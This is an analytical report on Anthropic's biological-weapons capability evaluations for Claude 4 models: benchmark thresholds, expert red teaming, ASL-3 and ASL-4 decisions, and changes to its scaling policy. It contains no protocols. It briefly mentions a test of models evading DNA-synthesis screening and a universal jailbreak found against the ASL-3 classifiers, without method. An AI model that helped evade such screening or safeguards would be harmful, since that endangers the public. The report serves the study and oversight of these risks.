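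The thresholds stayed at 50% and 80% even though the test had changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower scores suggest that the new tasks were harder or that Anthropic marked them more strictly. Either way, a model would need more ability than before to pass 80%, and could more easily fall below 50%. This makes Opus 4's score of 0.83 more impressive and Sonnet 4's result more concerning, because Sonnet 4 would presumably have scored above 69.7% on the old version, within about ten points of the 80% rule-in threshold.

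### DNA synthesis screening

SecureBio also built a test, using ten pathogens, of whether a model could get past the safety checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. Anthropic found that every model passed parts of the test but none completed it, and reported the same result for Opus 4.5. Unlike the virology tasks, this test still showed a clear limit on what the models could do from start to finish.

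## What did the tests of biology knowledge show?

The virology tasks and the DNA screening test required the models to produce designs and protocols. Three other tests on Anthropic's ASL-3 list are sets of graded questions. (A fourth set, on creative biology, concerns ASL-4.) People have answered the same questions, so Anthropic could base its thresholds on human scores.

### How SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test

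Questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) describe a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio wanted the test to measure tacit knowledge, the know-how that researchers usually pick up from colleagues because it is hard to put into words.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. They averaged just under six years of research experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions under double-blind conditions. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. It also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

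To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions from the areas in which they said they were strongest. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the week of the test's release, adds that the virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. They could also use the internet, and they scored 22.1% on average.

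### Why did experts score only 22.1%?

The question format partly explains the results. In the multiple-select version, each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

Suppose a question has five statements. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, whereas guessing the one right answer out of five would work 20% of the time. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get 22% of the questions right, so the experts' average is compatible with fairly good judgement of individual statements. OpenAI's o3, the best model in SecureBio's results at 43.8%, would need to judge each statement correctly about 85% of the time. On these assumptions, o3 doubled the experts' score by being only moderately better on each statement.

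Ho and Berg point out that models do worse on the multiple-select version than on the ordinary multiple-choice or open-ended versions. SecureBio also gave the experts the multiple-select version, so the format does not bias the comparison between them and the models.

Another reason is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus, and it suspects that models do well because they have learned from the written experience of the whole field. A model that outscores the experts therefore agrees more closely with a panel of specialists, which is probably related to being right but is not the same thing. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key.

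The images do not seem to explain why people found the test hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later AI model, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions without images, almost the same as the overall average.

### Was the VCT saturated?

Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' score of 22.1%. It ran the multiple-select version with ten worked examples in the prompt. Claude Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower, but all three beat the experts. Anthropic published the exact scores only in a chart.

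This was predictable from earlier models' scores. In SecureBio's own tests, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 33.6%, which put it at the 75th percentile of virologists on matched questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist.

Anthropic had used a more demanding threshold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. Experts did well only in their own specialities, so Anthropic required the model to perform consistently at expert level across all specialities. Anthropic reported that the model had passed the human baseline, but not whether it had met this requirement. The threshold for the Claude 4 models was simpler, but Anthropic's existing models were already above it, so a new model would have stayed below it only if it were much worse than its predecessors.

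Anthropic called the test saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human baseline. Ho and Berg think that label was probably a mistake, because the best score was only 43.8% and they find it implausible that faulty questions could account for the rest.

Both positions are reasonable, because the word has two meanings here. The VCT could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, since every recent Claude model scored above the threshold. But models still had plenty of room to improve on the test, so it could show which of two models knew more virology. Sonnet 4, for example, scored below its predecessor, which is mild evidence that it had not advanced in this area.

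Anthropic later gave low priority to saturated tests when it assessed Claude Opus 4.1, and the published results for that model do not include the VCT. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes the test again, and the card for *Claude Fable 5* (2026) uses it as an evaluation for CB-1, Anthropic's newer label for abilities relevant to non-novel chemical or biological weapons.

### Deloitte's questions about biological weapons

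The VCT covers standard methods that virologists use for legitimate research. Deloitte's 33 questions are about biological weapons, including specific steps in making them. In summer 2024, three groups answered the questions: novices with STEM degrees, an intermediate group with degrees in relevant fields, and experts with relevant PhDs. Outside experts graded the answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question.

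To reach Anthropic's threshold, a model had to match or exceed the experts on 27 questions, just over 80%. Anthropic treated the model's answers as a proxy for the answers of a novice using the model. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each did better than the experts on 17 questions. Anthropic reported a score of 18 for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The one-question drop between model generations means very little. Anthropic originally reported a score of 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then gave a score that differed by one question in a later document. Anthropic also considers the scoring unreliable because people grade the answers.

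Random grading errors are very unlikely to explain the ten-question gap between the Claude 4 models and the threshold of 27. Even if every comparison with the experts were a coin toss, a model would reach 27 only about once in 6,000 attempts. Systematic bias is harder to rule out, because graders who were consistently too strict with the models would have lowered the score on many questions. The published scores may also leave out ties, since the threshold counts questions on which a model matches the experts, but Anthropic reports only how many the model answered better. Opus 4 would have needed to tie on ten of the remaining 16 questions to reach 27.

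The more serious problem is the height of the threshold. If the comparison was with a typical expert's answer, another expert of the same standard would do better on about half the questions and worse on the other half. Seventeen out of 33 is about half. On that reading, both Claude 4 models knew roughly as much about these questions as someone with a relevant PhD, and Anthropic still placed them "well below the threshold of concern". (Anthropic does not explain whether it compared the models with the average expert or the best one. Seventeen would be more impressive against the best.)

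Matching experts was enough to reach the threshold on the VCT but probably not on Deloitte's questions. AI Frontiers criticizes companies for starting to set thresholds for concern so high that real virologists might not meet them. That criticism seems to apply here, because answering like a PhD would give the novices in the CBRN-3 scenario much more knowledge, though not necessarily more ability to use it.

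Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 no longer has a section on these questions. It also has none on the acquisition trial or expert red teaming, so Anthropic may have left out the tests that need people to take part or do the grading.

### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research, released the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench) in July 2024 to measure whether AI could be useful to biologists. It has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. Anthropic chose the four categories it considered most relevant to expert-level skill. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it performs at or above human level on all four.

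Opus 4 did so on three. The scores below are from Anthropic's August 2025 addendum, and the comparison with people is from the original system card.

| Task | What the questions involve | Claude Opus 4 | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigQA | Interpreting figures from scientific papers | 0.48 | Well below |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | 0.68 | At or above |
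| SeqQA | Analysing and manipulating biological sequences | 0.69 | At or above |
| CloningScenarios | Working through multi-step problems in joining and copying DNA | 0.55 | At or above |

Sonnet 4 also improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every category except FigQA, and Anthropic describes it as nearing the human baseline.

The human baselines vary in quality. Rodriques (2024) warns in *LAB-Bench*, FutureHouse's announcement of the test, that the baseline for CloningScenarios may be unreasonably low. Each question takes a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes, and many participants did not think the questions were worth the time. Models can also gain points on multiple-choice questions by eliminating unlikely options, without knowing how to work out the answer. Matching this baseline with a score of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence of expert skill.

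AI Frontiers gives an expert average of 79% on ProtocolQA, higher than Opus 4's 68%. Anthropic may have used a different baseline or a different version of the questions. If 79% is the right comparison, Opus 4 missed the threshold on two tasks rather than one.

The models were also at a disadvantage because Anthropic gave them no search or bioinformatics software, while FutureHouse let people use any tools except AI chatbots. SeqQA in particular includes tasks that are much easier with software, which makes Opus 4's score on it more impressive. The score may also understate what an attacker could get from the model, since the attacker could supply the software.

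A model had to reach human level on all four tasks, so falling short on FigQA alone was enough to fail the requirement. This makes sense only if a model must be good at reading figures to be dangerous, which is doubtful. People do well on FigQA, so a user could often read the figure and describe it to the model. Opus 4 was weak on FigQA but still beat virologists on the VCT, where about two thirds of the questions included an image.

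ProtocolQA questions ask how to fix an error inserted into a published protocol. Ho and Berg note that an attacker could look up the correct version, and that the artificial errors may not resemble the ones people make in a laboratory. They consider the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench.

Later models have come close to saturating several LAB-Bench categories and have scored above human level on CloningScenarios. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder successor, in which models must write their own answers and often find the relevant paper or data themselves. For the cloning task, they must write a complete protocol instead of choosing among options. The models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original test. Much of the success on LAB-Bench therefore seems to have depended on how the questions presented the problem.

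### Why a low score reassures more than a high score alarms

| Test | Threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 18 (first reported as 17) | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench subset | Human level on all four tasks | Not reached | Not reached | Reached on three |

None of these tests could have determined which safeguards each model needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 both scored above the VCT threshold, and Anthropic kept both at ASL-2. The two Claude 4 models scored the same on Deloitte's questions. Only on LAB-Bench did Opus 4 do better on several skills, but it did not reach the threshold there, and those skills are useful throughout molecular biology.

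The tests are still somewhat useful for ruling out risk, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge probably cannot help much with a weapon. Ho and Berg consider poor scores a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they find good scores highly ambiguous.

As an invented example, suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, that a dangerous model would pass a knowledge test 95% of the time, and that a harmless one would pass 60% of the time. A fail would lower the chance of danger from 20% to about 3%, while a pass would raise it only to about 28%. If harmless models also passed 95% of the time, a pass would not change the estimate.

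The pass rate among harmless models therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on the test. Ho and Berg give the VCT more weight than other question sets because it is difficult and covers practical virology, although they are sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions. By May 2025, however, models had been outscoring the median expert on the VCT for more than a year.

A low score is reassuring only if the model could not easily have done better and a dangerous model would need the skill being tested. It is doubtful that a dangerous model would need the skill FigQA tests. Deloitte's questions are more clearly relevant, but their grading was unreliable, and Opus 4's score of about half marks may already have meant expert-level knowledge.

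## What did biosecurity experts report, and what ruled out ASL-4?

In expert red teaming, specialists talk to a model at length and choose each question based on the last answer, so they can test things that the writers of a fixed question set didn't think to ask about. Anthropic used this method twice on the Claude 4 models. Deloitte staff judged how much the models could help novices, which is relevant to ASL-3. A single outside expert judged how much Opus 4 could help other experts, which is relevant to ASL-4.

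### What Deloitte's specialists found

Deloitte's team had extensive experience in biosecurity. Over three days, they put various scenarios to both helpful-only and standard versions of Claude and looked for points where a weapons effort would get stuck or where Claude's help would fail.

Anthropic set no numerical threshold for this test but asked for a detailed written judgement on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use. According to Anthropic's short summary, the specialists saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Its answers on some topics were more accurate and complete than before, but it still did poorly in other key parts. Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not enough to increase harm, and Deloitte rated it about equal to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

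Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding, though someone able to spot the errors might have got further.

The finding that Opus 4 substantially increased risk comes close to meeting the CBRN-3 threshold under its broader wording. The narrower wording requires the model to help all the way through deployment of a weapon, and the model's weak areas are strong evidence that it falls short of that.

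Several of Anthropic's outside red-teaming partners also reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic does not name these partners or explain what was different. Apart from Deloitte's staff, the system card mentions only one biology red teamer, the ASL-4 expert, who found no overall advance over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How much weight can unpublished reports bear?

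Red teaming can catch problems that fixed tests miss, because a specialist can notice a mistake that no rubric anticipated, point it out and see whether the model corrects it. Anthropic's ASL-3 scenario involves repeated exchanges over a long project, and only red teaming and the acquisition trial tested the models in exchanges with people.

However, specialists are imperfect stand-ins for novices. They know which questions matter and can recognise a bad answer, so they may get more out of a model than someone with an undergraduate degree could. On the other hand, three days is much shorter than the year the policy allows an attacker.

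The public cannot read the reports, so outsiders cannot check how many specialists took part, whether they agreed, what they meant by a substantial increase in risk, or whether they knew which model they were questioning. Ho and Berg note that companies often do not disclose who did the red teaming.

They add that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or report too little, because a worrying result creates extra work. By that reasoning, the finding on Opus 4 is more credible than the one on Sonnet 4. Anthropic published a judgement on Opus 4 that supported costly new safeguards, while the judgement on Sonnet 4 supported leaving things as they were. (The inference isn't airtight, since a company may also benefit from looking cautious.)

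The red teaming is also not fully independent of the other results. Deloitte graded the acquisition trial, wrote the bioweapons knowledge questions and helped develop the long-form virology tasks. Four of the six ASL-3 tests therefore depend partly on one consulting firm, and a misjudgment by its specialists could affect several results.

### What did the government institutes find?

The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4 for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy risks before its release, and Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of its capability report. Their findings on biology could have provided an outside check, but Anthropic published none of them, and neither institute appears to have done so. Anthropic mentions no such testing of Sonnet 4.

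The institutes had published results before. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) released a technical report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology and three other subjects. But only the American institute published its biology results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), a regulatory news summary. The institutes also published an account of their tests of OpenAI's o1, which included biology. Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg knew of published evaluations by the institutes only for those two models and for a group of unnamed models tested in May 2024.

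Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes also tested the classifiers that guard Opus 4. That work concerned the safeguards, not the model's biological abilities. The cooperation is voluntary, and its extent has varied since. Anthropic arranged no new government tests for Opus 4.1. For Opus 4.5, it described red teaming by the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but gave no results. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic more recently kept a model called Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing.

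### Why did Anthropic have to rule out ASL-4?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires ruling out the need for ASL-4 before any release under ASL-3, because ASL-3 security is not designed to stop every attacker. It excludes about ten groups with state-level resources, as well as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic's justification is that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. If Opus 4 could substantially help a state weapons programme, a state would have a reason to steal it, and ASL-3 security might not prevent the theft.

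A model could reach the relevant threshold, CBRN-4, by designing new weapons for a state programme, greatly speeding up that programme's existing work or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic added this threshold to its policy on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Opus 4, and described its work on ASL-4 threats as preliminary.

Anthropic had also not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards. Its policy committed it to defining the safeguards for a threshold before deploying any model that reached that threshold. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out ASL-4, it would presumably have had to delay Opus 4 until it had written and met a new standard. The company therefore had a strong commercial reason to find the model far below the threshold.

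### Creative biology

SecureBio's creative biology questions are about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways. Anthropic uses them as a weak proxy for the ability to invent new weapons, because testing that ability directly could produce dangerous information. Anthropic expects that a model scoring poorly on them could not help with creative weapons development, but it does not know what score would be worrying.

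The test had no human baseline in May 2025. SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%, and biologists with PhDs later scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Every Claude model in the table below scored well above both figures, so this comparison could not rule out ASL-4 for any of them. Anthropic instead counted a score similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as weak evidence against ASL-4.

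| Model | Average score | Best of 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.41 ± 0.10 | Not published |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.37 ± 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.45 ± 0.08 (later given as 0.47 ± 0.09) | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | Not published |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.524 | Not published |

Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have similar average scores, but the test is imprecise. If the ± figures are the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals and the two scores are independent, the difference between the models is 0.04 ± 0.13. This is compatible with anything from a 9-point drop to a 17-point gain, so the result rules out only a large improvement.

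The best-of-30 scores are much higher because the models' answers varied a lot between attempts. If each answer is either right or wrong, Opus 4 found the right answer at least once in 30 attempts for 81% of the questions.

Anthropic's reason for preferring the average was that an adversary could not tell which answers were correct. That reason is weaker for ASL-4, where the user is a state programme with laboratories and trained biologists. Such a team could discard many of the bad answers and test some of the rest. Checking 30 proposals for every problem would still be slow, so an expert team's realistic score is probably between 0.45 and 0.81. Anthropic published no best-of-30 score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is unclear whether Opus 4 improved by that measure.

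### Computational biology

The computational tasks give firmer evidence, because their thresholds do not depend on an earlier model. Anthropic developed six of them with the AI company Faculty.ai. The model has to analyse or engineer pathogens on a computer, using specialist software and large databases, and fix its own mistakes. Each task has a lower bound, below which a model clearly cannot do the task, and an upper bound, above which it succeeds. Models can earn partial credit, and specialists from both companies also read the transcripts.

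On four of the six tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 all scored clearly below the lower bound. On task 2, half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models were above that bound, and on task 4, a substantial number of outputs were above it.

Anthropic found a small amount of data leakage in some of the tasks. Models could score very highly by finding an answer in the scientific literature or remembering it from training instead of working it out. Neither method would help with a new pathogen, because no published answer would exist.

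Leakage tends to raise scores, so it does not weaken the evidence from the four tasks that the models failed. But it makes the two better results hard to interpret, because Anthropic does not report how many of the high scores came from leaked answers. On a strict reading, a model has not been ruled out on the two of six tasks where it scores above the lower bound. Anthropic still concluded that both Claude 4 models were "substantially far away" from speeding up this kind of work.

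### One expert over two days

Anthropic worked with one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity on the ASL-4 red teaming. Over two days, the specialist discussed ideas for biological weapons and their design with several helpful-only snapshots, then wrote a report on whether releasing the model would meaningfully help experts develop new threats.

The expert found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic considered far from the ASL-4 threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree.

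One person can judge only a limited range of biology, and a state programme would have far longer than two days. Still, the method can detect change. When Anthropic ran the same kind of test on Opus 4.5, the expert found some of the model's ideas for enhanced threats credible, unlike those of earlier models. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign. It is therefore mildly reassuring that the Opus 4 test produced no such finding.

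Anthropic defines CBRN-4 by how much a model improves the work of a team of biologists, but none of the three ASL-4 tests measured this for Opus 4. The closest evidence is the virology trial with PhD-level experts, in which Opus 4's uplift was 1.82×, below Anthropic's 2× signal. That result supports ruling out ASL-4. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift on the same task was only 1.32×, which suggests that Opus 4 was noticeably more useful to experts than its predecessor, although the red teamer and the creative biology scores had indicated little change.

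### The danger of comparing each model with the last

Anthropic warns that its creative biology test can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the fact that a model has crossed an important threshold. If each new model scored 0.05 higher than the last, every model would look comparable to its predecessor on a test this imprecise, but the score would rise from 0.41 to 0.81 in eight releases.

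The published scores have also risen in small steps, from 0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.524 for Opus 4.5. The total rise is about as large as the margin of error on the first score, so it is barely enough to confirm any improvement.

For this reason, Anthropic does not treat the creative biology results as strongly ruling out ASL-4. The same warning applies to the ASL-4 red teaming, which also relied on a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released that model before adding CBRN-4 to its policy, so the policy had not required the company to formally assess the model against that threshold. For CBRN-3, Anthropic avoids the problem by measuring every model against the online resources of 2023. Among the ASL-4 tests, only the computational tasks had similarly fixed reference points.

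Those tasks are the best published support for ruling out ASL-4 in May 2025. The conclusion was probably right, given how many basic errors Opus 4 still made, but Anthropic's claim that it could "confidently rule out" ASL-4 suggests stronger evidence than it has published. In June 2026, in the card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, Anthropic again concluded that its threshold for novel weapons had not been reached, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

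## Why was the ASL-3 designation precautionary and not confirmed?

Anthropic gave two separate reasons for releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. First, the evidence was too worrying to rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but too weak to confirm that it did. Second, before it had the final results, Anthropic had already decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 so that it could practise using the safeguards.

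### The argument from the evidence

Several of the most relevant results were worrying: the uplift in the acquisition trial, the score on the first virology task and Deloitte's findings on parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. A model with these results would have been hard to describe as "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

None of the results proved that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3. Every plan in the acquisition trial contained a critical failure, and probably no model could have reached the trial's upper threshold.

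More testing might have settled the question, but Anthropic notes that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. This is partly because halving the distance between a trial's result and the 2.8× line quadruples the number of participants needed. If the ± figures in the acquisition trial are standard deviations, placing Sonnet 4's uplift below that line with 95% confidence would take about six people per group, while doing the same for Opus 4 would take close to 120 per group.

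Even a larger trial would not have shown how much a written plan matters in practice. In the system card, Anthropic writes that it is not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model, which it has not published. It had also funded longer-term studies of laboratory skill, but in September 2025 it was still waiting for the results of a large one.

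While the answer was unknown, Anthropic had to weigh the two mistakes it could make. It does not set out this argument in its own documents, but Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, came close in an interview with TIME magazine. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes him as saying that when the company is not sure it can rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution". Kaplan contrasted most terrorist attacks, which might kill 10 or 100 people, with COVID, which killed millions.

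Using ASL-3 for a harmless model wastes money and annoys customers. The classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and Anthropic expects the security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. The opposite mistake, using ASL-2 for a dangerous model, could contribute to a pandemic. It is also harder to undo, because Anthropic can switch off a classifier but cannot recall stolen weights.

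Let *p* be the probability that the model is past the threshold, *c* the cost of using ASL-3 when ASL-2 would have been enough, and *L* the expected loss from using ASL-2 when the model needed ASL-3. Then ASL-3 is the better choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *p* is 30%, ASL-3 is better as long as *L* is more than about 2.3 times *c*. If *L* is a hundred times *c*, ASL-3 is better whenever *p* is above about 1%. These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has published a figure for *L*, which has to be adjusted for how few people would attempt such an attack and how many of them would fail. Anthropic calls these scenarios low-probability and high-impact, and admits that its own staff debate how large the risk is.

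The formula also assumes that the ASL-3 safeguards work. If they prevented only half of the expected loss, the break-even probability in the second example would rise from about 1% to about 2%. The safeguards are imperfect. According to Perrigo, a participant in Anthropic's bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak by the time of the release. Anthropic fixed it and paid the finder $25,000.

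A more serious problem is that the argument can justify too much. If *L* is large enough compared with *c*, almost any capable model should have ASL-3 safeguards, however reassuring its test results are. Anthropic's policy avoids this by exempting models that are sufficiently far below the threshold, so the decision depends mostly on how far is sufficient, which the policy does not define.

### Did Kaplan claim more than the system card?

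Most of what Kaplan told TIME agrees with the card. He said the worry was that the model might help a novice terrorist, "someone like Timothy McVeigh", make a weapon far more destructive than the bomb McVeigh used on a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. He added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

In a remark that sounds stronger, Kaplan said that a person could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The system card contains nothing so specific. Anthropic does not name a pathogen in its account of the acquisition trial or the virology tasks, and it reports that both Claude 4 models made errors that would have stopped many actors.

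Kaplan may have been referring to the probabilistic model mentioned in the card. Such a model could combine the estimated chance of success at each stage into an overall chance, which could be well above zero even if nobody in a small trial wrote a working plan, so his remark would be consistent with the card. But "might be possible" covers anything from a remote chance to a likely one, and nobody outside the company can tell which he meant without the model or its output. His remark is therefore better evidence of how seriously Anthropic's leaders took the risk than of what Opus 4 could do.

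Perrigo also reports Kaplan's claim that, in the uplift trials, Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than both Google search and earlier models. The published scores support this, but a model can do significantly better than a search engine and still provide an uplift in the acceptable range.

### The decision before the results

In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons.

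After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to put its next, most advanced model under the stricter ASL-3 protections "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected to need time to find and fix problems in them. Before Opus 4 was released, Anthropic added the new classifiers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, with the security company HackerOne, invited researchers to try to bypass them.

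Anthropic had planned to apply the ASL-3 label to Opus 4 even if the evidence was unclear, so the label alone does not show that the test results were alarming. Anthropic does not explain what it would have done if the tests had clearly placed the model below the threshold.

Preparing early probably also made it easier for Anthropic to be candid about those results. Under the old policy, a model that reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic later acknowledged that the policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025 the new safeguards were ready, so Anthropic could admit that it had not ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold without having to delay the release.

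Releasing Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards also had a drawback, since it left Anthropic with much less reason to find out whether the model needed them.

### Was it a choice or an obligation?

"Precautionary" suggests that Anthropic did more than it had to. The company's documents are inconsistent on this point.

| Document | Wording | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, main text | If the company cannot show that a model is far enough below, "we will act as though" it has crossed the threshold | Obligation |
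| The same policy, in a footnote | Anthropic may be unable to rule out the risk "and thus choose to implement" the safeguards | Choice |
| Anthropic's announcement, background | In the same situation, "we are required to implement" the higher standard | Obligation |
| The same announcement, rationale | The policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" | Choice |
| Anthropic's system card | The company could not conclusively rule out ASL-3, "which led to our precautionary decision" | Choice prompted by the evidence |

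The main text of the policy did not allow Anthropic to release Opus 4 under ASL-2. It requires ASL-3 when Anthropic cannot rule out the ASL-3 risk, and Anthropic had stated publicly that it could not.

By Anthropic's own account in the announcement, the requirement also covers models whose status it has not yet determined, so an unfinished assessment would not exempt Claude Opus 4. The policy also doesn't provide for a long period of uncertainty under ASL-2. Under the policy, testing and the decision that follows should ideally take about a month after a model becomes notably more capable.

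Anthropic could have held Opus 4 back, kept testing, and released it under ASL-2 if the results eventually showed that it didn't need ASL-3. To release the model in May, Anthropic had to use ASL-3.

Wording that implies a choice, such as "allows", fits the earlier decision better. Anthropic went beyond what its policy required when it decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not the model had been shown to need it. The test results then turned that voluntary plan into a requirement. Anthropic describes the plan and the requirement together in the announcement, which is probably why the page uses both "required" and "allows".

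The designation was therefore precautionary in the sense that Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the model needed them. But the term may wrongly suggest that Anthropic could have released the same model, with the same results, under ASL-2.

Anthropic had imposed even the obligation on itself. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy contained an "escape clause" that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic did not use it for Opus 4.

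A confirmed finding would have led to the same ASL-3 protections and the same check for ASL-4 as the precautionary designation. But it would have ruled out the return to ASL-2 that Anthropic was keeping open, and it would have committed the company to claiming that its product could significantly help novices obtain weapons of mass destruction.

### Did Anthropic loosen its commitments as ASL-3 came due?

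On the day of the release, the freelance journalist Lovely (2025) argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had abandoned one of its earliest promises. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would not build a model at one level before knowing how to recognise the next. In May 2025 it released a model under ASL-3 without having done everything it had promised.

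An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the standards work. The company later added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise was more specific. Anthropic had also promised that, before training an ASL-3 model, it would define "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4.

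Lovely is right that the promise changed, but Anthropic dropped it seven months before releasing Opus 4, which makes the change less suspicious than the article's title suggests. Anthropic also ran three biology tests for ASL-4 on the model. These partly made up for the missing evaluations, but they were a poor substitute because two of the three had no fixed threshold. If Anthropic had had to define its warning signs before training the model, it might have discovered this problem earlier.

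A reader who commented on the article suggested instead that Anthropic may not have technically broken the promise, because it had only treated Opus 4 as though it had reached ASL-3. That may be literally correct, but a promise about preparing for the next level would be worth little if a company could avoid it by leaving the current level undetermined.

Lovely also found that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not explicitly mention the change, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it. The spokesperson objected to the idea that Anthropic can rewrite its policy at any time, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely answered that the Trust itself seemed to be behind schedule. It was due to appoint three of the company's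 five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

The second change took effect on 14 May, eight days before Opus 4 came out, when version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights against "sophisticated" insiders, a category that includes any employee who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic considered the change minor, but in the discussion under the article, Lovely called it a more significant retreat than the one about ASL-4.

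The importance of this change depends on how many employees fall into that category, which Anthropic does not disclose. The change is small if it covers only a handful of engineers, but if most technical staff can request access, the standard excludes one of the more obvious ways to steal a model. Anthropic did introduce a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and it promised further work on sophisticated insiders. Still, it changed the standard days before having to meet it, which makes it harder to tell whether the company improved its security to meet the standard or weakened the standard to fit its existing security. This objection bears directly on the designation, because the designation's value as a precaution depends on the safeguards behind it.

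### The company as its own judge

Perrigo notes that Anthropic alone decides whether it has complied with its policy, and that the only external penalty for breaking it is damage to its reputation. This is a particular problem for a precautionary designation, which depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic decided what counted as close to the threshold and which findings to publish.

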